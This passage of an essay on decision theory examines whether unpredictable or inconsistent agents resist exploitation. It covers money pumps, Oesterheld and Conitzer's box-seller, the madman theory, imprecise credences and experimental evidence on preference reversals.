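He could avoid this loss by walking away. But suppose he follows causal decision theory and so judges an act only by its likely effects. Nothing he does now can change what is in the boxes. The seller can't have predicted that he would buy both, so at least one of them contains 3 dollars. His credences for money in box 1 and in box 2 must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. He expects to gain at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.50 dollars by buying that box, so he buys it.

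He loses because the seller can predict his choice and he ignores the evidence his choice gives him about her prediction. His credences obey the probability axioms, unlike the barbecue man's, and once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the seller can profit on average with any predictive accuracy above one half, if she chooses the prize carefully. Suppose she is right 55 per cent of the time and puts 2.10 dollars in a box instead of 3. The buyer expects to gain at least 0.5 × 2.10 − 1 = 0.05 dollars, but he loses about 0.055 dollars on average.

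They also turn the expected loss into a certain one. On Monday, the seller offers not to bring the boxes on Tuesday if he pays her 20 cents. He knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday if she brings them, and from Monday's point of view this will cost him 25 cents on average. So he pays the 20 cents, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. The tenant who paid her letting agent to go away was in much the same position, except that her preferences were cyclic and his aren't. (One might object that a bookmaker isn't supposed to know more than the victim. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that someone else could predict the buyer and fill the boxes, and the seller could then sell them without looking inside.)

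A private coin would rescue the buyer. If he lets a fair coin choose the box, and the seller has put the money in one of them, he finds it half the time however good she is at predicting people. His average result is then

0.5 × 3 − 1 = +0.50 dollars

But causal decision theory doesn't require him to toss the coin. By his own calculation, tossing it can at best tie with choosing the better box. He might break ties alphabetically instead, which the seller could predict. She could also put an extra cent in box 1 every time, which may be enough to remove the tie.

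The seller can also adapt to the coin. She may not be able to predict how it lands, but the buyer's decision to toss it could be as predictable as any other decision. Suppose she leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts a toss. If she is right, a buyer who tosses the coin pays a dollar for nothing. This version might not make her any money, because a buyer who suspects that both boxes are empty will stay away. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore suggest another version, in which she can watch him choose and empties the boxes if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing it now causes him to lose the money, so he has a reason not to toss it even under causal decision theory. He goes back to choosing a box himself, and she earns 25 cents again.

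Some causal decision theorists also require that a choice still look best to someone who knows he will make it. If the coin is truly private, only tossing it passes this test. But if the seller leaves the boxes empty when she predicts a toss, no choice passes, including buying nothing.

Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that the offer is a "devastating counterexample" to the standard form of causal decision theory. They point out that a deterministic computer program is perfectly predictable to anyone who has its source code, which answers the objection that sufficiently accurate prediction is impossible. They also mention several theories on which the buyer declines. Under evidential decision theory, he treats his choice as evidence about what the seller predicted. Under another, he considers several probability estimates and judges each box by the most pessimistic one. I find declining more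 natural advice than tossing a coin, because it may be difficult to keep the toss private from a good predictor, whereas the seller can't make money from someone who won't buy.

### How well people and animals randomise

Most people probably give a good predictor the small advantage she needs. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors by predicting its opponent's next move from past moves. By October 2020, it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61 per cent more often than it lost. Excluding ties, it won about 62 rounds in 100, compared with the 50 it would expect against a player choosing at random. Its opponents were volunteers with little at stake, so they may not have been trying very hard.

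People asked to write down a random series of heads and tails tend to avoid long runs. *Making Sense of Randomness* (Falk and Konold, 1997) puts their usual rate of switching at about 60 per cent, compared with 50 for a fair coin. A player who switches 60 per cent of the time in matching pennies still shows heads in half of all rounds, so she looks safe by the formula |2p − 1|. But a rival who always bets on a switch wins 60 rounds in 100 and takes an average of 20 cents a round from her.

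Professional athletes have more practice and more to lose. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta's *Professionals Play Minimax* (2003) analyses 1,417 penalty kicks. Kickers have a natural side, which for a right-footed player is his own left. The share of kicks scored depended on which side the kicker and the goalkeeper each chose.

| | Goalkeeper covers natural side | Goalkeeper covers other side |
|---|---|---|
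| Kicker shoots to natural side | 69.9% | 92.9% |
| Kicker shoots to other side | 95.0% | 58.3% |

If a kicker always used his natural side, goalkeepers would soon learn to go that way, and he would score about 70 per cent of the time. By the minimax calculation, he should use that side for 61.5 per cent of his kicks, so that he scores about 80 per cent of the time whichever way the goalkeeper goes. Kickers actually used it 60.0 per cent of the time. Goalkeepers covered that side 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with the 58.0 per cent that minimax prescribes. Palacios-Huerta also found that players' choices didn't depend on their previous ones.

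Tennis players came close to this but were less random. In *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), Mark Walker and John Wooders studied serves in ten important matches, dividing the points into 40 groups by server and side of the court. A server who mixes correctly should win equally often with serves to the receiver's left and right, since otherwise he should use the better serve more. The two win rates differed significantly in only one group, and chance alone would produce about two. But the servers switched direction too often to be random, like the people making up coin tosses. Servers may be less random than footballers because they choose again within a minute and remember their last choice, whereas a footballer may wait weeks for his next penalty.

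Many animals flee erratically, which biologists call protean behaviour. The experimental evidence that this makes them harder to catch is mixed. In *Unpredictable movement as an anti-predator strategy* (2018), Richardson and colleagues had human volunteers play the predator in virtual reality and try to keep their aim on moving prey. The volunteers were less accurate when the prey's path was more complex. However, making the rules behind the movement more random didn't reliably protect the prey, because the effect of randomness in one part of the movement depended on the other parts.

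In a 2022 experiment with real predators, Andrew Szopa-Comley and Christos Ioannou used small robots to move artificial prey away from a hunting fish, the blue acara. When the prey always fled in the same direction, the fish learned to adjust their speed before the prey moved, approaching faster if it would flee straight away from them. When the direction varied, the fish could not prepare in this way, so they adapted by approaching at an intermediate speed and accelerating harder during the chase.

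### Refusing a threat

Irrational behaviour can also protect against threats, as in a well-known example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to start shooting his children unless he opens his safe. The man expects the robber to kill the whole family either way, because they could identify the robber's car. So he takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He staggers about, saying that he loves his children and that the robber should therefore kill them. Torturing or threatening him is now useless, so the robber's best option is to flee before the police arrive.

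Parfit called this "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery", after the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that being obviously rational isn't always an advantage in a conflict. Parfit concluded that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. But the man wasn't saved by being unpredictable.

Suppose that compliance brings the threatener G and that carrying out a threat after a refusal costs him K. If his victim complies with probability c, and he always carries out refused threats, his expected gain from making one is

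cG − (1 − c)K

This is positive when c is greater than K/(G + K).

For example, a man threatens to smash a shop window unless the owner pays him 300 euros. Smashing it would cost him the equivalent of 100 euros, mainly because the police might catch him. The threat is worth making if she is more than 25 per cent likely to pay (100/(300 + 100)). If she tosses a fair coin to decide, he gains 0.5 × 300 − 0.5 × 100 = 100 euros on average. The same strategy protected Anna in matching pennies, but it makes the shop owner an attractive target. If she rolled a die and paid only on a six, he would lose about 33 euros on average and should leave her alone, but never paying would protect her at least as well.

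Knowing that she will refuse deters him. If he thinks she will probably pay, he makes the threat, and when she refuses she loses her window. Some shops therefore put up a sign saying that the staff can't open the safe. The staff are then entirely predictable, and the robber has to give up. The drug in Parfit's story works like the sign because, although it makes the man hard to predict in many ways, it leaves no doubt that threats won't get the safe open.

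If the window would cost 1,000 euros to replace, the owner will want to pay the 300 once she faces a sincere threat, even if she had decided to refuse. To keep refusing, she must either be resolute or arrange things so that she can't pay. The formula also assumes that the man always carries out refused threats. A bluffer who walks away loses nothing, so he can profit from any chance of payment, and only a firm policy of refusal prevents this. If the man enjoys breaking windows, K is negative and nothing she does about payment will deter him.

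### Leaders who seem mad

Seeming irrational might also help the person making the threats. Few people would believe a sane leader who threatened to start a nuclear war over a minor dispute, because he would suffer terribly from it himself. If he seemed mad, they might give in. Daniel Ellsberg and Schelling developed this idea during the Cold War. Richard Nixon called it the "madman theory" and hoped to use it to frighten North Vietnam into ending the war. *Trump's erratic, chaotic shifts in strategy follow a long tradition* (Latham, 2026) connects the theory with Donald Trump's sudden reversals over tariffs and military force.

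The theory considers how likely war is if the other side refuses a demand, but not how likely it is if the other side gives in. Suppose a country would lose 10 units by giving in and 100 from a war. Giving in is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of war by more than 10 percentage points. If the leader threatening the country seems sane, the chance of war might be 5 per cent if it refuses and zero if it gives in, so it refuses. If he seems mad, the chance of war after a refusal may rise to 30 per cent. But the country may also doubt that a madman will be satisfied with what he gets. If the chance of war after giving in rises to 25 per cent, giving in lowers the risk by only 5 points, so the country still refuses.

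The political scientist Roseanne McManus gives this as the main reason why a reputation for madness tends to backfire. In *Perhaps Putin thinks acting crazy is a good strategy* (2022), published by Good Authority, she adds that erratic leaders may not carry out their threats either, so a leader who seems calmly certain to act can be more convincing. In one of her examples, American officials thought Nikita Khrushchev might carry out his 1958 threat over Berlin, but they didn't give in. His reputation for madness faded when he failed to back up his outbursts with force.

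*Crazy Like a Fox?* (McManus, 2019) was the first published test of the theory on a large number of cases. McManus measured leaders' reputations for insanity by how news reports described them. Such reputations are rare. The press called fewer than 8 per cent of the leaders in office between 1986 and 2010 insane, even casually, and fewer than 2 per cent regularly. She later found a coding error in her measure of relative military power and published corrected results in *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2020).

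McManus also tested whether a leader's reputation for madness deters other countries from starting disputes in which they threaten or use military force. Across 62,384 cases, each a pair of leaders in a given year, countries were more likely to start such a dispute when the other leader had a strong reputation for madness. Where the chance of a dispute would otherwise be 0.7 per cent, her estimate implies a chance of about 6 per cent. The result held when she used only news sources from outside the United States and when she compared only similar cases.

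This doesn't prove that the reputation caused the disputes. Journalists may be quicker to call a leader mad when his country is already close to war. McManus partly addresses this by using reputations from the year before, but a quarrel can last for several years. A few leaders also have a large influence on the result. Saddam Hussein appears in 12 of the 20 cases that affected the estimate most.

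In the other part of the test, McManus examined whether targets responded with force or threats of their own in 759 disputes that had already begun. They did so in 42 per cent. Targets were more likely to resist when the leader who started the dispute had a strong reputation for madness, and the estimate implies a rise from 42 to about 59 per cent for an average dispute. But only about 14 of the disputes involved such a leader, and the effect disappeared when McManus averaged reputations over five or ten years. A slight reputation for madness seemed to help if the leader's country had less than about 40 per cent of the two countries' combined military power. This fits her explanation fairly well, since a weaker country is less able to make further demands after the other side has given in.

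Experiments have given the theory more support. Marwan Sinaceur and colleagues, in *The advantages of being unpredictable* (2013), found in three experiments that people conceded more to a negotiator who alternated between emotions, such as anger and happiness, than to one who was consistently angry. But those people were negotiating a single deal and had little reason to fear that the other side would attack them after getting what it wanted.

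In *Madman or Mad Genius?*, Schwartz (2023) ran five survey experiments on political leaders and found that seeming mad gave them a limited advantage over foreign opponents. It also put them at a significant disadvantage at home, where a leader has to persuade people to trust him with the weapons he is threatening to use.

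## What random variation does to an agent who trades

Tossing a coin protected Anna in matching pennies because Ben had to choose before he saw her choice. A trader is in a better position than Ben because he makes an offer, waits for the answer, and collects his fee only if the answer is yes.

Some people on LessWrong nevertheless think that erratic people are hard to pump. One commenter claimed that vague preferences and unstable preferences both protect against money pumps, and added that money pumps don't seem to happen in real life. Another suggested that people save themselves by leaving matters undecided until the last moment, and by getting tired and giving up after a few trades. In the comments on *Money pumping*, a post on the same forum, its author said nearly the opposite, that anyone whose preferences change for no good reason is completely open to being pumped.

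These claims are about different kinds of people. Someone may have fixed preferences but answer erratically, or change her preferences, or have no definite preference, or stop trading. A few simple models show how much each of these protects her from exploitation.

### Erratic answers

The tenant with cyclic preferences pays 10 euros for each move round her cycle of three flats. Suppose she accepts each offer only with probability p, independently of her other answers, perhaps because she often doesn't open her post. If the letting agent can repeat an offer as often as he likes, he needs 1/p offers on average for each fee. If she accepts one offer in four, he needs twelve letters on average to take her round the cycle and collect 30 euros. At one letter a week, she pays about 130 euros a year instead of 520. Her erratic answers slow her losses but don't limit the total.

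The result depends a good deal on the assumption about repeated offers. She would pay p + p² + p³ fees on average, or about 3.28 euros, if the letting agent made at most three offers and gave up at the first refusal. But a real letting agent has no reason to give up so easily.

He might give up because letters cost money. If each one costs him a euro, he loses money on a tenant who accepts fewer than one in ten. Such a tenant is safe from him, but when letters offer her a real bargain, she also ignores more than nine in ten of them.

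In the terms of *Money pumping*, the tenant's cycle is a strong money pump, which puts both sides back exactly where they started, so that the trader can run it again at once. What limits her loss is the chance that she notices. Suppose that after each full cycle of three moves there is a probability d that she sees what is happening and never deals with the letting agent again. If d stays the same from one cycle to the next, she goes round 1/d times on average, and her expected loss is

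3 × fee / d

| Chance of quitting after each cycle | Average number of cycles | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 60 euros |
| 1/5 | 5 | 150 euros |
| 1/20 | 20 | 600 euros |

The formula doesn't contain p, so a tenant who accepts every offer and one who accepts every tenth offer lose the same amount on average, unless the second leaves town before the letting agent has finished trading with her. Erratic answers might increase her loss, because she is less likely to notice three fees spread over twelve weeks than three in an afternoon. If that lowered her chance of quitting from 1/2 to 1/5, her expected loss would rise from 60 euros to 150.

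In another LessWrong discussion, *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, someone compared volatile preferences to quantum encryption, where an eavesdropper can't read a message without alerting the receiver, who then changes strategy. On this view, a trader can exploit a cycle of preferences only a few times before the victim notices and fixes it. That may well be true of a person who changes her preferences because she has caught somebody exploiting them, but the argument doesn't cover preferences that change at random.

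### Preferences that flip

Suppose a phone company has one tariff with more data and another with more calls, and lets its customers switch at the start of any month for 5 euros. A woman's ranking of the two flips with probability q each month, although she has learned nothing new and her phone use hasn't changed. She starts on the tariff she prefers and switches whenever the other one looks better. She pays one fee per flip, or q fees a month on average. If q is 0.3, that comes to 18 euros a year.

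The company doesn't need to predict her ranking, because it leaves the offer open and she accepts when her ranking changes. When q is 0.5, her ranking each month is as unpredictable as a coin toss, and she pays 30 euros a year. She is perfectly predictable both when q is 1 and when q is 0, but she pays 60 euros a year in the first case and nothing in the second. Her loss therefore depends on how often she changes her mind, not on whether anyone can predict the change.

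One might object that she gets what she wants every month, so the fee buys her something. Similarly, someone in the LessWrong discussion argued that a person who prefers pizza one day and tacos the next may have wanted a tasty meal all along and just be tired of pizza.

The answer depends on how much the right tariff is worth to her. Suppose the tariff she currently prefers is worth 1 euro a month to her, and each time her ranking flips, she expects the new preference to last at least a year. Switching then looks like a gain of at least 7 euros after the fee. But her preferences last only a little over three months on average. If she never switched, she would be on her preferred tariff about half the time, which is worth 50 cents a month. If she always switches, she gets the full euro but pays 1.50 a month in fees, so she is a euro a month worse off than if she never switched. In general,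 if the right tariff is worth b a month, always switching does worse than never switching when the fee is more than b/(2q). She could avoid the loss by noticing how short-lived her preferences are.

A contributor to the discussion described a man who behaved rather like this. He would buy a new games console, realise he could no longer pay his rent, and sell the console for much less than it had cost. A few months later, he would do it again. His friends apparently liked him partly because he sold them things cheaply, and they didn't need to predict his moods to get these bargains. The story is second-hand, and someone replied that his losses came from bad budgeting.

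### Two prices for one bet

Beliefs can vary at random too. Suppose a woman will take either side of a bet that pays $1 if it rains on a certain date next month. Each morning she sets the price at $0.40 or $0.60 with equal probability, although she has no new evidence. Her credences may still be coherent every morning, since she can price a bet on "no rain" so that the two prices add up to $1.

A trader who buys a ticket from her on a 40-cent day and sells it back on a 60-cent day makes 20 cents whatever the weather. He waits two days on average for each price, so he completes a pair of trades about every four days. This assumes that he knows she names only these two prices, that she doesn't connect his visits, and that he can finish before the date of the bet.

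Being unpredictable made the football supporter safer because her confidence moved only once. The woman with two prices keeps returning to both, so the trader can wait for each price without predicting when it will come. This wouldn't work if she were coherent and new evidence were moving her price. After a fall from 0.60 to 0.40, a trader who knew no more than she did would then have no reason to expect a rise.

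Organisations may quote two prices more often than individuals do. A former dealer in rare books told the LessWrong discussion that he once bought a book from a shop and sold it back the next day for, as he remembered it, fifteen times as much. The shop had priced the book long before, its value had since risen, and nobody remembered it was on the shelf. Others objected that the shop didn't have inconsistent preferences, because it had acted on different information on the two days. Even so, the dealer could profit from the difference between the old price on the shelf and the new one at the counter. He said this happened regularly until shops began keeping their stock lists on computers.

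A seller can also profit from random variation across many customers, each of whom he meets once. Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, consider people who look at one earlier buyer of a lottery and buy if that person's experience was good. For example, an investment that gains 10 euros with probability 0.9 and loses 200 with probability 0.1 loses 11 euros on average, but nine people in ten will happen to look at a satisfied customer. The seller can profit without knowing in advance who will buy. Rubinstein and Spiegler show that such exploitation can occur through speculative trade in an asset with no intrinsic value. According to a working-paper version, *Money pumps in the market* (2006), the market limits how large the exploitation can be.

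### What can still defeat the exploiter

Erratic answers do give some protection, because they make a person's preferences harder to discover. Suppose the letting agent wants to know which of two flats the tenant prefers. If she picks her preferred flat nine times out of ten, the majority of three answers will be right 97 per cent of the time. If she picks it only six times out of ten, he needs about 65 answers for the majority to be right 95 per cent of the time. One LessWrong commenter argued that a pump isn't worth running if discovering the cycle costs more than a trader can expect to make from the few rounds he gets. A tenant who will probably quit after two cycles is worth 60 euros to the letting agent, which wouldn't pay for many interviews. But he can avoid the interviews by posting a list of fees for every possible move and letting her come to him, as the phone company does.

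The trader may also be left holding something he doesn't want. If he has bought a rain ticket for 40 cents and the woman will name only one more price before the bet is settled, he has an even chance of being stuck with it. If she will name ten more, the chance is less than one in a thousand. The risk is larger with goods that lose value. A dealer who buys a woman's winter coat, expecting her to want it back, may still have it in spring, and he loses more the longer she takes to change her mind.

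Finally, an agent's preferences may be too weak to exploit. *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump*, a LessWrong post, describes an agent whose preferences are cyclic but so slight that she won't pay even the smallest fee anyone can charge. A trader could try to charge her less than the smallest coin by making her owe a dollar with a tiny probability, but he needs a physical way to produce that probability. One reader suggested a lottery ticket, with the dollar due only if the ticket wins. The reply was that even a one-in-a-billion chance of owing the dollar might be too much for her. She would happily trade round the cycle all day for free, without losing anything. The post concedes that she is almost indistinguishable from someone who doesn't care which option she gets, so her case gives little reassurance about the tenant, who cares enough about flats to pay 10 euros.

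### A margin on each side

Even if her credence kept varying, the woman with two prices could protect herself by buying only at 10 cents or more below her figure for the day and selling only at 10 cents or more above it.

| Her figure for the day | Most she will pay | Least she will sell for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The trader can now buy for no less than 50 cents and sell for no more than 50 cents, so he can no longer profit. In general, if her figure stays within a certain distance of its average, a margin of that size on each side is enough to prevent his profit.

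The margin protects her, but it also makes her miss good trades. Suppose a neighbour offers to sell her a ticket for 35 cents, and the right credence is 0.5. Without the margin, she would buy the ticket on any day, with an expected gain of 15 cents. With it, she turns him down on half of all days.

Many philosophers think that a careful person should have such a gap between her prices anyway, because her evidence may not support an exact credence. In an example from Elga (2010), *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It would be odd to be exactly 54 per cent confident that the next object will be toothpaste. A range, say from 0.1 to 0.8, is more natural, and philosophers call this an imprecise credence. Someone with this range might buy a one-dollar ticket only below 10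 cents and sell one only above 80. If she sticks to that, a trader who buys a ticket from her and sells it back will lose more than 70 cents.

Elga argues that imprecise credences are still irrational because they can make a person turn down a guaranteed gain. In his example, the person knows she will be offered two bets on a proposition H, one immediately after the other. She cares only about money, values every dollar equally, and won't change her mind about H between the bets.

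| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 |

Bet B amounts to buying a $25 ticket on H for $10, or 40 cents per dollar. Bet A amounts to selling the same ticket for $15, or 60 cents per dollar. Together, the bets let her do what the trader did to the woman with two prices. Anyone with a precise credence will accept at least one of them, because B is attractive above 0.4, A is attractive below 0.6, and every number is either above 0.4 or below 0.6. But if her credence is the range from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value of A ranges from +$12.50 to −$5, and that of B from −$7.50 to +$10. It seems she may decline both bets, and so end up with nothing when she could have had $5 for certain.

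The margin that protects her from losing money to a trader therefore also stops her from making money from him. Elga regards declining both bets as plainly irrational, though he admits he has no further argument for this. Isaac Levi, one of the first defenders of imprecise credences, accepted that a rational person could decline both. She hasn't lost anything, and Gustafsson doesn't treat missing a certain gain as a sign of irrationality either. But Elga's case is harder to excuse than that of the man who is offered euros without end, because she gets only two offers and knows about both.

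Elga considers several rules that would let her keep her imprecise credence and still take the $5. She could bet as if her credence were the midpoint of the range, 0.45, but then she would value a $100 ticket at exactly $45, which seems no better supported than an exact credence. She could narrow her range to fit her choices, so that refusing A leaves her with a credence between 0.6 and 0.8 and a reason to accept B. But by the same rule, a person who decides to wear a rain poncho would become more confident that it will rain. She could also plan to accept B if she refuses A, or require her choices to make sense as a sequence. Elga objects to both because bet B has the same consequences whether or not someone offered her A first, and she cares only about those consequences. Defenders of resolute choice would disagree with this objection.

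She can also avoid refusing both bets by looking ahead. Suppose she judges each option by the lowest expected value that any credence in her range gives it. Bet A alone then scores −$5 and bet B alone −$7.50, so she would refuse either if it were the only bet offered. But if she has already accepted A, adding B guarantees her $5, while stopping at A scores −$5, so she would accept B. If she has refused A, she would refuse B too. When she considers A, she can therefore foresee that accepting it leads to $5 and refusing it leads to nothing, so she accepts. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, conceded that his argument does not work against this rule. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argue that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable series of choices, and that Elga assumes too much.

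As Elga noted in his correction, the rule sometimes makes people pay to avoid relevant information. *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) develops a related problem into a money pump that works on a wide class of people who prefer to bet where the odds are known. Suppose one urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, another holds red and black balls in unknown proportions, and someone draws a ball from each. A woman would rather have a $100 ticket on red from the known urn than on red from the unknown one, and the same goes for black.

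She is about to learn whether the two balls match. If they do, the two tickets on red are worth the same, and so are the two on black. If they don't, red from the known urn wins exactly when black from the unknown urn does, and black from the known urn wins exactly when red from the unknown urn does. So if she still preferred the known urn for red, she would have to prefer the unknown urn for black. For at least one colour, therefore, she can foresee that she will stop preferring the known urn whatever she learns.

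Suppose the colour is red, and she holds the ticket on the known urn. A trader will offer her the other ticket plus a cent once she has heard the news, and she knows she will accept. At present she doesn't want that to happen, so she pays him a small fee to withdraw the offer, just as the tenant paid the letting agent. She could have kept her ticket for free by refusing to pay and then refusing to swap. The argument assumes that she can always rank the tickets and that, after learning something, she considers only the outcomes still possible.

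Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, doubts that people with imprecise credences can use foresight, because it requires them to predict their own choices. She compares them to someone who sees a large jar of sweets for a moment and has to say whether it holds at least 150. He will give an answer, but a passing feeling or a coin toss could easily have changed it. Similarly, a person whose credence in rain ranges from 0.1 to 0.8 will reliably buy a ticket that pays one dollar if it rains when it costs 5 cents and refuse it at 90 cents, but at 45 cents she decides on a whim.

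In Mahtani's example, a bookmaker offers such a person two tickets at ten o'clock, one for 50 cents and one for 51, and she buys both. Five minutes later, he says the betting slips have blown away, cancels all bets and offers her the same tickets again. This time she may well refuse both. If she bets like this, she can't work out in advance what she will do about bet B, so the defence from foresight fails. Mahtani thinks the defences from planning and from judging whole sequences survive her argument, provided their proponents can answer Elga's objections. She is also uncomfortable with Elga's own position, because if rational people always had precise credences and bet accordingly, almost everybody would be irrational in the everyday sense.

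Mahtani's account also shows why vague preferences and volatile ones shouldn't count as the same defence. Her examples are about buying, but suppose a woman is just as erratic about selling, and tosses a coin whenever a price falls between 10 and 80 cents. A trader keeps offering her a ticket for 75 cents until she buys it, then keeps offering her 15 cents until she sells it back. He needs about four offers and makes 60 cents, three times what he made from the woman with two prices. If she instead refused every price inside her range, he would make nothing. She could also protect herself by keeping track of her trades, since no single credence would justify both buying a ticket for 75 cents and selling it for 15.

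## Evidence on inconsistent people in laboratories and markets

Most of the victims and traders discussed so far have been hypothetical. To find out what happens to real people, experimenters have mostly used a kind of inconsistency that psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated in 1971 with pairs of bets like this one.

| | Chance of winning | Win | Otherwise lose | Expected value |
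|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-bet | 35/36 | $4 | $1 | $3.86 |
| Dollar bet | 11/36 | $16 | $1.50 | $3.85 |

The P-bet offers a high probability of winning, and the dollar bet offers a large prize. Many people said they would rather play the P-bet but put a higher price on the dollar bet, a pattern called preference reversal.

### Trading against a reversal

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) explain in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* how a trader could profit from inconsistent preferences. Suppose a woman would rather play bet A than bet B, but says she would sell A for no less than $3 and B for no less than $5. She has $2 in her pocket.

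| Trade | What she holds afterwards | Her money |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | No bet | $2 |
| She buys B for $5 | Bet B | −$3 |
| She swaps B for A | Bet A | −$3 |
| She sells A for $3 | No bet | $0 |

She has lost $2 without playing either bet. Her preferences form a cycle like the tenant's, except that one of the three options is a sum of money. By her prices, she prefers B to $4 and $4 to A, but she also prefers A to B.

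She loses money on these trades only if she will buy B at the price she named as a seller. If she would pay no more than $3 for B, she would break even, so a gap between her buying and selling prices would protect her here too.

Arkes and colleagues searched the literature for reports of such losses. They found 107 articles that dealt with cyclic choices and money pumps or Dutch books, but none described anyone being repeatedly exploited because of cyclic choices among three or more options. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the articles were chosen for matching certain search terms and did not all report attempts to exploit someone.

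They also looked through 1,036 articles on preference reversals and found only four that tested whether people lost money by reversing their preferences. In these four, the experimenters traded against the participants' reversals and watched what the participants did next.

| Experiment | Before or early on | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Chu and Chu (1990), at most two trades | 39 reversals | 5 reversals |
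| Chu and Chu (1990), no limit on trades | 55 reversals | 1 reversal, after three trades |
| Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) | Reversals in 33% of cases | Half that after three rounds, under 5% after nine |
| Cherry and Shogren (2007) | 54 participants | Reversals in only 2 of them after three rounds |

In the remaining experiment, by Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien in 1985, participants kept reversing their preferences as often as before, though they hadn't done so very often to begin with. But the average reversal cost them 39 per cent less, presumably because their two prices had moved closer together.

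Arkes and colleagues conclude that people quickly learn to avoid preference reversals, or at least to make far fewer of them. This conclusion fits three of the experiments well but the 1985 experiment only in part. The participants had unusually good conditions for learning, because the trades came one after another and each participant could see that she had the same bets as before but less money. The tenant who pays three letting agents over several years gets no such feedback. The participants also lost money at first, so a trader who met each of them only once could have kept his profit.

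People seem to learn less reliably when nobody trades against them. Cox and Grether (1996) had participants price the bets in an auction, and reversals became much rarer over five rounds. But Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2010) found no decline over six rounds with real money. In Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), market experience eliminated the usual reversal but made the opposite one more common, in which people choose the dollar bet but put a higher price on the P-bet. Arkes and colleagues point out that participants in such experiments can't easily see what a reversal costs them, because nobody charges them for it.

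### Other kinds of incoherence

Arkes and colleagues also searched for losses from framing effects, where people choose differently between the same options when the wording changes. For example, a shopper may buy mince labelled "90 per cent lean" but not mince labelled "10 per cent fat". Hundreds of experiments have produced such effects, but the only ones that came close to measuring a loss were about negotiation. Negotiators who thought in terms of possible gains usually reached more agreements than those who thought in terms of possible losses. In some of these studies, the negotiators were business students whose course grades could depend on how many agreements they reached. But thinking in terms of losses sometimes led to higher combined profits, so it isn't clear which framing left people worse off.

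In 2011 a member of Arkes's three-person team asked about 1,000 researchers on a professional mailing list for cases in which incoherence had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. The researchers suggested ten studies, and the team thought only one of the new ones deserved a closer look. In that study, people placed imaginary bets that broke the rule that two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen. A 1983 experiment had found much the same with real payoffs. Neither study tested whether people would keep betting this way after someone had taken their money.

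Some evidence counts against the idea that inconsistency is generally expensive. In 2011, Berg, Eckel and Johnson gave more than 800 people 72 problems and measured whether their preferences were consistent over time. Those who were inconsistent over time and violated expected utility theory earned more on average than those who did neither, even after the researchers allowed for attitudes to risk, household income and success at school. Nobody was trying to exploit them, so the result doesn't show how they would have done against a trader.

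A study of beliefs about medical tests had a similar result. For *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) interviewed 133 men, nearly all of them economists, at the annual meeting of the American Economic Association. They asked how likely a man with prostate cancer is to test positive on a common screening test, and how likely a man who tests positive is to have the cancer. The laws of probability connect these two figures to the share of men who have the disease and the share who test positive, so the interviewers could check whether each man's answers were consistent. They could also compare his other beliefs with published figures. For example, the men put the lifetime risk of prostate cancer at 27 per cent on average, but the published figure was about 18.

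The men with consistent beliefs were, if anything, less accurate than the others. Berg and colleagues also found no sign that inconsistency affected whether a man had taken the test. They calculate that they would almost certainly have detected a correlation of one third between inconsistency and inaccuracy, but could have missed a weak one. The example of the woman who bought her rain ticket from the meteorologist makes their result less surprising, since she was coherent but poorly informed.

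Arkes and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for losses from inconsistency isn't evidence that there are none. Many researchers may have thought the link too obvious to test. Others may have looked for losses, found none, and been unable to publish the result.

### Consistency and wealth

Experiments last an hour or two, while a person's wealth reflects decades of decisions, so economists have tested whether consistent people end up richer. This requires measuring consistency from choices alone.

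Suppose a woman buys fruit in two weeks with different prices.

| | Apples | Pears | What she buys | What she pays | Price of the other week's fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | €2 | €1 | 6 apples, 2 pears | €14 | €10 |
| Week 2 | €1 | €2 | 2 apples, 6 pears | €14 | €10 |

In week 1, she could have had the second basket for 4 euros less, so she seems to prefer the first. In week 2, she could have had the first basket for 4 euros less, so she seems to prefer the second. No fixed ranking explains both purchases, assuming she always prefers more fruit to less. A common measure of consistency, devised by the economist Sydney Afriat, is the largest fraction of her budgets we could keep and still remove the conflict. Her budgets would have to shrink from 14 euros to 10, so she scores 10/14, or about 0.71, compared with 1 for a perfectly consistent shopper.

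Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, applied this measure to a sample of Dutch adults. According to a 2013 version, 1,182 people each made 25 choices online. In each choice, a participant divided points between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that both were equally likely to. The exchange rate between the accounts changed between choices, much as the price of apples and pears did. Younger, richer and better educated people were more consistent.

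The main result was that, among households with similar incomes, education, occupations and family structures, those whose financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth on average. In an earlier version from 2011, the result changed little when the researchers also allowed for past income, risk tolerance and the results of a personality test.

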